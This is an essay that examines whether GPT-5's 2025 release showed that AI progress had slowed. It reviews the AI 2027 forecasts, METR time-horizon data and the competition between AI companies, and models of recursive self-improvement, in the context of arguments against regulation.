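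The most striking claim about takeoff in the months before OpenAI released GPT-5 came from the company's head, Sam Altman. He wrote on his blog in June 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He titled the post *The Gentle Singularity* and remarked that things were so far less weird than one might expect, so he wasn't describing a sudden machine takeover. Still, anyone who believed that summer that a takeoff was under way could have got the idea from him.

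### *AI 2027* on the summer of 2025

The most detailed forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), appeared in April 2025, four months before Sacks's post. It told the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 to the end of 2027. Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who didn't check the publication date could have taken the earlier scenario for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the years since. OpenAI hired him in 2022, and he left in mid-2024.

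The mid-2025 chapter of AI 2027 is titled "Stumbling Agents". In it, companies advertise AI assistants that can order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet, but few people use them. The agents are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and social media is full of stories about tasks they have bungled. Meanwhile, more specialised agents start to change how programmers and researchers work. A reader of this chapter would not have expected GPT-5 to start a takeoff, or even to work very well at launch.

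OpenBrain doesn't have much of a lead in 2025 either, with rivals three to nine months behind. Early in 2026, several competing models, including one that anyone can download, match or exceed the model OpenBrain has on the market, and OpenBrain responds with a better one. The public doesn't move on from "maybe the hype will blow over" until late 2026.

Progress speeds up once AI starts doing the research. The scenario measures this with a multiplier on algorithmic progress. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain achieves in one week what would have taken a week and a half without AI. The multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026, about 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September. Total progress speeds up less, because in the scenario about half of it comes from adding computing power, which doesn't accelerate. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes AI improve about five times as fast.

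These multipliers turn a small gap in time into a huge gap in ability. In August 2027 OpenBrain's Chinese rival is only two months behind, partly because it has stolen one of OpenBrain's models. At a multiplier of 25, two months of algorithmic progress is worth about four years at the ordinary human rate. The trailing American companies see that they can no longer compete and push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but by then OpenBrain has too much support from the President for them to succeed. In the scenario, then, it is too late to pass the law by the time one company has visibly pulled ahead, which is a version of the timing problem that the slowdown argument leaves open.

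*AI 2027* was a story about a possible future, and its writers attached a lot of uncertainty to it. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding job at an AI company faster and more cheaply than the best human engineer, was 2030. The writers said the events of 2027 might plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, and in July 2025, before GPT-5 came out, they moved their superhuman coder median a year and a half later. Because the title names only one year, readers could easily make the mistake of thinking the writers were sure about 2027.

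### How the scenario did in 2025

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project reviewed its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It measured how fast reality had moved relative to the AI 2027 scenario on each numerical forecast, and put the overall pace at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's. It also judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on track.

Results varied widely around the average. The worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The best score was 72 percent in April 2025, and the scenario forecast 85 percent by the middle of the year, but the best model reached 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the expected gain. On OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, the scenario forecast a rise from 38 percent to 65. A commenter quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* put the actual score at 60 percent on 4 August, about four fifths of the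 expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached around $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion forecast, and its valuation reached $500 billion a few months later than forecast.

The 65 percent depends on some debatable choices. AI Futures Project averaged the scores by category. Averaging the individual forecasts would have given 75 percent, and taking their median would have given 84. It preferred categories because seven of the fifteen forecasts were about computing power, which would otherwise have dominated. The score for time horizons was 1.04 using the model's central path, or 0.66 using the originally published graph, which contained an error. The estimate of how much AI speeds up research also scored badly, but a member of the grading team explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting point. Forecasters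 who grade their own work have an incentive to be generous, but AI Futures Project chose the less flattering average and published the alternatives, which makes the grade more believable.

A pace of 65 percent doesn't delay the forecast by much. The scenario's takeoff starts about 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the speed, it would start after 32 months, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029. The writers then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, and arrived at a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's own median for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. So the evidence of 2025 moved their forecasts later, as Sacks would have wanted, by a year or a few years. But officials deciding in 2025 whether to pass a law would still have faced a forecast of AGI within two or three presidential terms.

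For Sacks's purposes, the clearest mistake in AI 2027 was overestimating the leading company's advantage. The scenario put rivals three to nine months behind OpenBrain, but in February 2026 its writers estimated the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. One reader replied that it no longer made sense to call any company the leader because each was ahead in different areas, which was close to Sacks's point about specialisation.

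The same criticism had come from within the safety movement as soon as the scenario appeared. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, wrote in *Thoughts on AI 2027* that treating one company as three or more months ahead was "very wrong", because the main companies were within "spitting distance of each other". He expected them to stay close, partly because researchers change jobs and take ideas with them. MIRI is among the most pessimistic AI safety organisations, so believing that the companies are closely matched evidently doesn't stop someone from being a "doomer". Kokotajlo's worries don't depend on a single leader either. He told 80,000 Hours that with "one to five companies" in control of the best AIs, about ten artificial minds might end up deciding almost everything.

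### Forecasts that were too slow

Other forecasters also made mistakes, which puts the advocates' failures in context. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants, some of them subject experts and others "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of 2025 and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

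The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. The experts gave it 8.6 percent. In July 2025, less than three weeks before the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that experimental models had reached the gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems. Christiano and Yudkowsky had disagreed about the same question in 2021, when Christiano put the chance at 8 percent and Yudkowsky at more than 16. All of them thought it would probably not happen, but Yudkowsky, who had the most extreme views on takeoff, came closest.

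Forecasters underestimated AI in the case of the medal, but they have overestimated other technology. In the same tournament, superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the true figure was 0.01 million, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Forecasts about AI also went wrong in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey from the start of 2025 that asked people where several measures would stand by the end of the year. AI Futures Project reports that respondents expected 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, against an actual 81, and underestimated the AI companies' revenue by about half. A politician could therefore have found a forecast to support a claim that AI was slower than expected, or that it was faster.

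| Who | When | Prediction | For which date | Probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2008 | One project overtakes the world within weeks or hours | No date | None given | Untested |
| Researchers surveyed in Bostrom's book | 2014 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2022; 2040; 2075 | 10%; 50%; 90% | Not by 2022; later dates open |
| Christiano | 2018 | World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | No date | More likely than not | Untested |
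| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI wins Mathematical Olympiad gold | By 2025 | 2.3% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | 2025, or within two years | "Probably" | Not in 2025 |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Models can do an AI researcher's job | By 2027 | "Strikingly plausible" | Open in mid-2026 |
| Amodei | October 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest | None given | Open |
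| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | None given | Failed for code in general |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Agents impress in demonstrations but are unreliable | Mid-2025 | None given | Broadly right |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Leading company three to nine months ahead | Late 2025 | None given | Zero to two months |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027 | One of the likeliest years; medians later | Not yet due |

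### What the advocates said afterwards

MIT Technology Review asked 20 prominent people in AI safety whether GPT-5 had changed their minds, and published interviews drawn from those conversations in December 2025. Most said that their timelines to dangerous systems had lengthened slightly over the past year, according to the introduction that Obsolete reprinted. "Thank God we have more time," said Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher. The interviewees were still as committed to AI safety as before. Kokotajlo, who had attacked the posts by Sacks and Krishnan, complained that AI policy "seems to be getting worse".

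Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who wrote a book on keeping AI under control, said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". This was consistent with what he had been saying for about a decade, that superintelligent AI would probably arrive within his children's lifetime, which leaves room for a wait of many decades. It would be fairer to accuse the movement as a whole of changing its argument after a bad summer. Aschenbrenner's essay and *AI 2027* got so much attention because they said that something enormous might happen in three years, and campaigners benefited from that urgency while it lasted.

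Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that the latest change in timelines, a delay of a year or two, was small compared with the one before it. People in the field had long expected AGI to be many decades away, she said, and most now expected it within a few years to 20 years. She thought that even the possibility of AGI within 30 years would be a very big deal and a reason to have many people working on safety. Her argument is a better reply to Krishnan than to Sacks, because it is about when AGI will arrive. It also relies on the experts' dates being roughly right, and those experts had just revised them.

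### Which predictions failed

The forecasts that events in 2025 refuted were mostly specific and short-term: Musk's date, Amodei's 90 percent figure and the SWE-bench score predicted in *AI 2027*. The evidence also went against Aschenbrenner's expectation of a durable lead and the three-to-nine-month lead that *AI 2027* gave OpenBrain. Sacks had made a valid point about the latter six months before the scenario's writers conceded it.

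The prediction of a takeoff driven by self-improvement is untested, because it concerns what happens once AI does most of the work of AI research, and in August 2025 no company had an AI that could. If Sacks meant that advocates had predicted a self-improving model would leave the others behind by the summer of 2025, that prediction doesn't appear in Bostrom, Christiano, Aschenbrenner or *AI 2027*. The closest to it is the guess that Yudkowsky's institute made around 2001. However, the fact that companies were still level that summer doesn't support the advocates' theory of takeoff, since the theory merely allows companies to stay level until research is automated.

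## What one model release can show about the pace of progress

GPT-5 came too early to test predictions about 2027, but many people took it as evidence on the more modest question of whether AI progress had slowed. They inferred the speed of a whole field from the reception of one product. This assumed that GPT-5 was a fair sample of what AI companies could do in August 2025 and that people compared it with the right predecessor, and both assumptions had problems.

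### Why GPT-5 was a poor measuring point

GPT-5's name led people to expect a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Transformer quoted Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5 at OpenAI, as saying that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as the model before, and that GPT-5 had not. GPT-5 therefore couldn't show what another hundredfold increase would achieve, so it is weak evidence for Marcus's claim that scaling had "lost steam".

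Marcus could reply that a company with faith in scaling would have kept scaling. Altman attributed the decision to a shortage of chips. In a passage that thezvi reproduced, he said OpenAI could have made "another giant model", but many people would have wanted to use it and OpenAI would have had to disappoint them. It therefore aimed for a smart model that was cheap to run. Marcus and Altman could both be right, because the expense of serving a larger model can limit scaling even if the model is smarter.

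OpenAI had also spread the improvement since GPT-4 over several releases, so most of it was already familiar by August. In Obsolete's direct comparison of the two models, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 on a composite of leading benchmarks and GPT-5 scored 69. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8 percent and GPT-5 solved 65 percent. The price of processing a million tokens (words or pieces of words) fell from $37.50 to $3.44.

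Dean Ball's reply to talk of a slowdown relied on the same point. He wrote that the year of progress from GPT-4 Turbo to o3 had outdone the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in "performance and utility". Utility is partly a matter of opinion, and he had picked an unusually good year, the one in which reasoning models arrived. Still, his comparison shows how much the apparent pace of progress depends on the choice of endpoints. GPT-5 looked like a small step from o3 but a very large one from GPT-4.

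Some comparisons with GPT-4 seemed to show a slowdown. A New Scientist journalist pointed Obsolete to MMLU, a test of general knowledge, on which scores rose from 44 percent with GPT-3 to 86 percent with GPT-4, and then by only a few points with GPT-5. But scores can't exceed 100 percent, so GPT-5 couldn't have matched the earlier gain of 42 points. Obsolete preferred METR's time horizons, which have no such ceiling. They rose from nine seconds for GPT-3 to five minutes for GPT-4, a factor of about 33, and then to two hours and seventeen minutes for GPT-5, a factor of about 27. Obsolete acknowledged that this suggested a relative slowdown, but it probably conceded too much, because the first increase took 34 months and the second took 29. The horizon doubled about every 6.7 months in the first period and about every 6.1 months in the second.

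Finally, a launch shows what a company has chosen to sell. OpenAI was not selling the experimental model that had reached a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad in July, and most ChatGPT users were using the company's fast, cheap models. According to thezvi, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, argued that progress looks steady at any fixed speed and price, but faster to people who look at slower, more expensive models, and faster still to those who can see unreleased ones.

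Zvi Mowshowitz called the result a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment". In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released r1, a reasoning model that many people took as proof that China had caught up. Mowshowitz thought r1 was good but well behind the best models, and that people overrated it because of a misleadingly low cost figure, an attractive app and lucky timing. He thought the same kinds of factors led people to underrate GPT-5. Users complained about the launch, many judged the fast model instead of the thinking model, and earlier releases had already delivered the most impressive gains. His account explains well why people might underrate GPT-5, but finding out whether progress had slowed requires measuring it.

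### GPT-5's time horizon

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, then finding the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely between tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

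METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, described GPT-5 as "somewhat above-trend". The trend was that the length of tasks models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) noted that recent progress might have been faster. GPT-5 scored 26 minutes at a success rate of 80 percent, much lower than its score at 50 percent. That November, METR tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which scored 2 hours 42 minutes at 50 percent. METR considered this result on trend.

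In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated its measurements with 228 tasks instead of 170, including more than twice as many that take a person at least eight hours. GPT-5's horizon rose to 214 minutes. The model hadn't changed, and METR attributed the differences mainly to the new tasks and random noise. The 55 percent revision was larger than the original 47 percent gap between GPT-5 and o3. The new figure was also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 117 to 480 minutes. (METR corrected a separate statistical mistake in March, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives GPT-5's horizon as three hours.) A single METR measurement is therefore weak evidence too, though better than the mood on launch day.

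### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule shows how far each piece of evidence should move someone's opinion. The probabilities here are made up for illustration. Suppose that in July 2025 someone thought there was a 20 percent chance that AI progress had fallen well below its earlier trend. Suppose also that a lukewarm release has a probability of 0.8 if there is a slowdown and 0.5 if progress is on trend. The 0.5 may look high, but a broken router, excessive hype or a decision to build a cheaper model could each spoil the launch of a model that was on trend. After the lukewarm release, the probability of a slowdown is:

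(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.16 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 29%

Now add METR's result. Suppose an on-trend time horizon has a probability of 0.3 if there is a slowdown, since the measurement is noisy, and 0.7 if there isn't:

(0.16 × 0.3) ÷ (0.16 × 0.3 + 0.40 × 0.7) = 0.048 ÷ 0.328 ≈ 15%

On these numbers, people who became more inclined to believe in a slowdown on 7 August were right to do so, but they should have changed their minds only a little, and then changed them back when they saw METR's figure. For the launch alone to raise the probability from 20 to 50 percent, a lukewarm reception would have to be four times as likely under a slowdown as it would be if progress were on trend. Someone who started at 50 percent, however, would rise to 62 percent after the launch and fall to 41 after METR's result, and could reasonably still take a slowdown seriously.

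The second step treats the two pieces of evidence as independent once we know whether progress has slowed, but they aren't quite, because reviewers and METR judged the same model. A model that disappoints reviewers is more likely to do badly on METR's tasks. If a lukewarm reception lowers the chance of an on-trend METR result to 0.25 under a slowdown and 0.5 otherwise, the final probability of a slowdown is 17 percent instead of 15.

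A more serious objection is that a slowdown starting in the spring of 2025 would have been hard to detect by August. Even if progress had stopped after o3, GPT-5 would have had a horizon of about an hour and a half, which was within METR's margin of error for its actual score. Raising the 0.3 to 0.5 to allow for this gives 22 percent, slightly above the example's starting probability.

### What happened next

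METR's later readings kept rising, and so did its uncertainty about them.

| Model | METR published | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 (revised January 2026) | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 (revised January 2026) | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 (revised January 2026) | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
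| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h | 5 h to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 h | Beyond METR's reliable range |

Anthropic makes the three Claude models. OpenAI also set a record in this period with GPT-5.2, but Lee reports that Opus 4.6 came out two months later with a horizon twice as long. METR was already running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do when it tested Opus 4.6. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who stressed that the measurement is noisy ("we really mean it"), and concluded that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. METR now warns on its web page that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

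Progress was less even at higher success rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Opus 4.5's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate was only 27 minutes, one minute more than GPT-5's. In December 2025 a sceptic could have cited this as evidence of four months without progress. By the following spring, the figure for Mythos Preview was about four hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

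Scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also rose, from 150 for GPT-5 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Naam, a rise of about five points on the index has usually accompanied a doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon, so 17 points would correspond to roughly a tenfold increase. OpenAI has since released a newer version, Astra 6.2, as thezvi noted in *AI #196*.

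Sacks was right that GPT-5 hadn't set off a loop of self-improvement. METR later gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up a small language model's training, which volunteers had already made very fast. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported that GPT-5's apparent gains were random noise, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speedups of about 1 and 1.5 percent.

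By November 2026 there was evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, at least at one company. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and found that the company's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and thought that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

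Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two of METR's caveats: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending. Even thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The dispute is over whether progress sped up, and nobody in it thinks that Anthropic's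 slowed down.

Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that the abilities most useful for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. None of this evidence was available in August 2025, so it can't settle whether people were reasonable to suspect a slowdown then. But it is strong evidence against anyone who still cites GPT-5 as proof of a slowdown.

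### Benchmarks and real work

The sceptics' best argument is that all these measurements overstate how useful the models are. METR itself published some of the evidence for this in its *Research Update* (2025), five days after the GPT-5 launch. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The model's code passed the automatic tests in 38 percent of attempts. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and found none good enough to add to the project as it stood. Most had too few tests of their own, poor documentation or messy code. The four that had passed the automatic tests still needed an average of 26 minutes' work, on tasks that took the original programmers about 1.3 hours.

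This was a small study of one older model, and the two projects had unusually strict standards. In a later, larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers of such projects reviewed 296 pieces of code from five models, including GPT-5. They would not have merged roughly half of the code that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for maintainers rejecting some good human code. METR pointed out that the models, unlike a human programmer, had no chance to respond to feedback and try again.

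These results are evidence of how good the models are, but a slowdown is a claim about how fast they are improving. If benchmarks always overstate models' ability by the same proportion, a model that doubles its score has still become twice as good. The sceptics' argument requires the gap between benchmarks and real work to be widening. METR found some sign of this, since the share of code that maintainers would accept grew 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests. But METR called the evidence weak, and the difference largely disappeared when it looked only at models that had been the best of their time.

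Naam has stronger evidence that the gap is widening. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 about their own researchers' use of AI to calculate that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are more than 30 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predict.

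Part of the difference in length arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well can be up to ten times faster. The slow growth is harder to explain. Researchers may hand over more difficult jobs as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate at any given length. Or Naam may be right that benchmark progress carries over poorly to real research. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct, but the slow growth is a much better argument for a slowdown than the launch of GPT-5 was.

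Trends can also break. METR fits an exponential curve to its data because that curve matches the past better than the alternatives it tried. However, a curve that later flattens out looks almost exactly like an exponential early on, so a good fit can't rule out a plateau next year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January 2026 revision, gives a specific reason to expect slower growth. It attributes the recent pace to reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but not once it became a large part. The post forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR has warned that progress could also speed up, through a new algorithm or an especially large increase in computing power.

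### What would have justified the claim

A good case for a slowdown would have needed about a year of results from several companies. If time horizons had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-5's revised figure, the best model in August 2026 would have had a horizon of about 12 hours. If the best model from any company had reached only four or five hours by then, the trend would clearly have broken. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, though with a very wide margin of error, and Mythos Preview exceeded that by May.

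The case for a slowdown would be stronger if other measures fell behind at the same time, including some with scores well below the maximum and some that track real work. It would be stronger still if a company had trained a model with far more computing power and gained little from it, because that would test scaling directly. Price matters too. If the best models stopped improving while models of the same quality became ten times cheaper, progress would have shifted to lowering prices, and more people could afford the capabilities the best models already had, including any dangerous ones.

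In August 2025 Sacks and Krishnan had evidence from one flagship model from one company. The company had chosen to make the model cheap, and the best available measurement put it on or slightly above the trend. The monthly data on real research that might have supported their argument covers only 2026. Legislators who want to tie rules to the pace of progress would also need a long record, and would have to keep adding harder tasks as the old ones become too easy for models.

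## Whether closely matched labs remove the case for regulation

Sacks's argument relied more on how close AI companies were to one another than on how fast they were moving, so evidence that progress continued doesn't rebut it. He saw the close race as a sign that no runaway was under way, and competition as a safeguard against concentrated power. Someone who accepts both claims might conclude that the market already provides much of what people want from regulation.

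### How close the companies are

The most quoted evidence comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena uses the votes to give each model a rating, like a chess player's. In early 2023 OpenAI's best model was 205 points ahead of Google's, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. By March 2026 the top four companies were within 22 points of each other, with Anthropic ahead of xAI, Google and OpenAI. Under the usual chess formula, voters would prefer the leader's answer about 76 percent of the time with a 205-point lead and 53 percent with a 22-point lead.

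Arena probably makes the models look more alike than they are. If two models answer an everyday question well, a voter cannot tell which would be better at AI research. Stanford HAI also reports criticism that companies can test several variants of a model on the site, and that training on Arena data raises a model's score there.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which doesn't depend on votes, also shows a close race. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times by the summer of 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Some of these changes were between models from the same company. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.0 in Epoch AI's table, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, which replaced it at the top, scores 150.5, a difference far smaller than the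 margin of error.

Epoch AI found that models anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average difference in score was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The same gap can therefore look like four months or eight, depending on how one converts points into time. The gap also hasn't shrunk steadily. On Arena, downloadable models were 7 points behind in August 2024 and 49 points behind in March 2026.

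All these figures describe models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it ranks a model, and its table lists an unreleased Google DeepMind system, the AI co-mathematician, without a score. A company whose model was starting to improve itself might well keep it private for a while, so the rankings could miss the self-improvement that Sacks thought they ruled out.

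### A three-month lag under steady and accelerating growth

Even perfect rankings would leave a problem. For example, if one company always reaches the leader's current capability three months later, and capability grows exponentially at about 4 percent a month, the leader will always be about 1.13 times as capable as the follower.

Now suppose that each improvement speeds up the next, so that capability follows a steeper curve:

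capability = k ÷ (T − t)

Here k is a constant, t is the present date in months, and T is the date at which the formula would reach infinity. The follower is three months behind on the same curve, so the ratio between the two companies is (months left + 3) ÷ (months left).

| Months before T | Leader's advantage, steady growth | Leader's advantage, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.13 | 1.125 |
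| 12 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.13 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 4 |

Two years before T, nobody could tell the two races apart from the gap alone. The follower stays three months behind, but far more progress happens in three months at the end than at the beginning. The formula must fail before T, since nothing real reaches infinity, but it shows how late the gap can open. The close race of August 2025 was good evidence against a takeoff that autumn, but almost none against one in 2027, when *AI 2027* had placed it.

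Sacks has a good reply, which is that companies copy each other by reading each other's papers, hiring each other's researchers and training models on the output of rival models. Suppose the follower improves in the same way as the leader but also closes a fifth of the remaining gap each month by copying. The gap then narrows until about five months before T, when the leader's growth rate reaches 20 percent a month and begins to exceed the copying rate. After that the gap widens again, but from almost nothing, and with one month left the leader is still less than 3 percent ahead. In this version there is a takeoff, and the companies stay nearly level almost to the end of it.

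The result is sensitive to the copying rate. If the follower closes only 5 percent of the gap each month, the leader is about 1.8 times as capable with a month left. Copying is also likely to become harder during a takeoff. Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them, but if AI agents make most of the discoveries, they will know fewer of the ideas worth copying. A company can also stop releasing its best model, so that rivals can't train on its outputs. A rival that copies an algorithm still needs the chips to run it.

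Dario Amodei, whose company is in the race, has written that because AI can eventually help build smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes him among several people who take the possibility seriously. Whether he is right depends on how well rivals can copy the leader and on whether AI does speed up AI research.

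### How strongly AI speeds up AI research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), is the most careful attempt to measure this feedback. They ask how much faster AI research would go if algorithms were 1 percent more efficient, with the number of people and chips held fixed. If discoveries come less than 1 percent faster, growth gradually slows toward zero. At exactly 1 percent, growth is exponential, and above that it accelerates by itself. The accelerating column in the table shows the 2 percent case, in which doubling the level of technology quadruples the speed of progress.

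By this test, a machine that can do AI research would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, although the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to one.

Cunningham and colleagues turn the condition into a product of three numbers, which has to exceed 1:

- **The return to research**, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives 1.
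- **The effect of algorithms on capability.** Using Epoch's index, they put this at about 6.5.
- **The effect of capability on research effort.** This is the least certain, so they work out how large it would have to be.

Since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The estimated figure since coding agents appeared is around 9 percent, based on what AI engineers report about their own work. Multiplying 6.5 by 0.09 gives about 0.6, which is below the required 1. By this estimate, the feedback was too weak for a runaway in September 2026, though it was getting stronger.

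A different choice of inputs could reverse this result. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one estimate in the paper has it, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and 9 percent is more than enough. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort as a whole is growing faster than threefold a year, the threshold is higher than 15 percent. AI companies could settle much of this by publishing how they divide their research budgets. In a note on the paper for METR, two of its authors wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

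More direct measurements vary widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview reported a factor of about four. Both figures rely on people judging their own output. METR also tested whether AI models could speed up the training of a small language model. It estimated that volunteers who had worked on this earlier had needed about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work, for each 1 percent gain, The Decoder reported, though METR called the figure very uncertain. The best AI model gained about 1.5 percent on a budget of up to $10,000, so if it spent most of that, people were still cheaper. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, and starts from the common observation that AI so far picks only the low-hanging fruit.

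An acceleration might also stop soon after it starts. Suppose training a model has two equally expensive parts, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by half, then hardly changes until AI gets good at the other part too. Experiments could be a part that AI struggles to make cheaper. According to one estimate, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs, so a company with a million brilliant AI researchers might not have enough chips to keep most of them busy. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but their results were inconclusive. If the acceleration were this short, the leader would pull ahead for a while, but its rivals would have time to catch up.

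METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 is about as consistent with a one-time speedup as with the start of a runaway. A company can double its speed once, through a better method or a bigger budget, and then continue at the new speed. Something like this had happened before, when an earlier acceleration found by Epoch AI coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. METR's estimate also covers only one company, and the convergence argument depends on whether the others sped up as well. Dean Ball expects that they will. He predicts in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that within a year or two each of the leading American companies will have an effective workforce of tens and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. If he is right, AI research could become very fast without any company pulling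 far ahead.

### Competition and concentrated power

Sacks's worst case, in the post that Marginal Revolution reproduced, was "a marriage of corporate and state power". He reasoned that an official could control what AI tells people much more easily if everyone used the same AI. With several strong companies, one might refuse, and users could switch to it. A supporter could add that regulation might itself lead to such an alliance, because an agency that approves models has power over the companies that make them, and because large companies can afford lawyers more easily than small ones.

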